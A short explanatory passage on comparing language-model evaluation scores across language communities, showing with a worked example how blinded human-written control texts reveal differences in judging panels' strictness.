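If every community writes its own test, scores also become hard to compare. Suppose a model passes 80% of the time in one community and 60% in another. The model may be worse in the second language, or the second panel may be stricter. One remedy is to mix in texts by human writers, as the Romansh study did with human translations, without telling the judges which are which. If human texts pass 95% of the time in the first community and 62% in the second, the second panel is much stricter. The model is 15 percentage points behind human writers in the first community but only two behind in the second, so it did better in the second than its score suggested.
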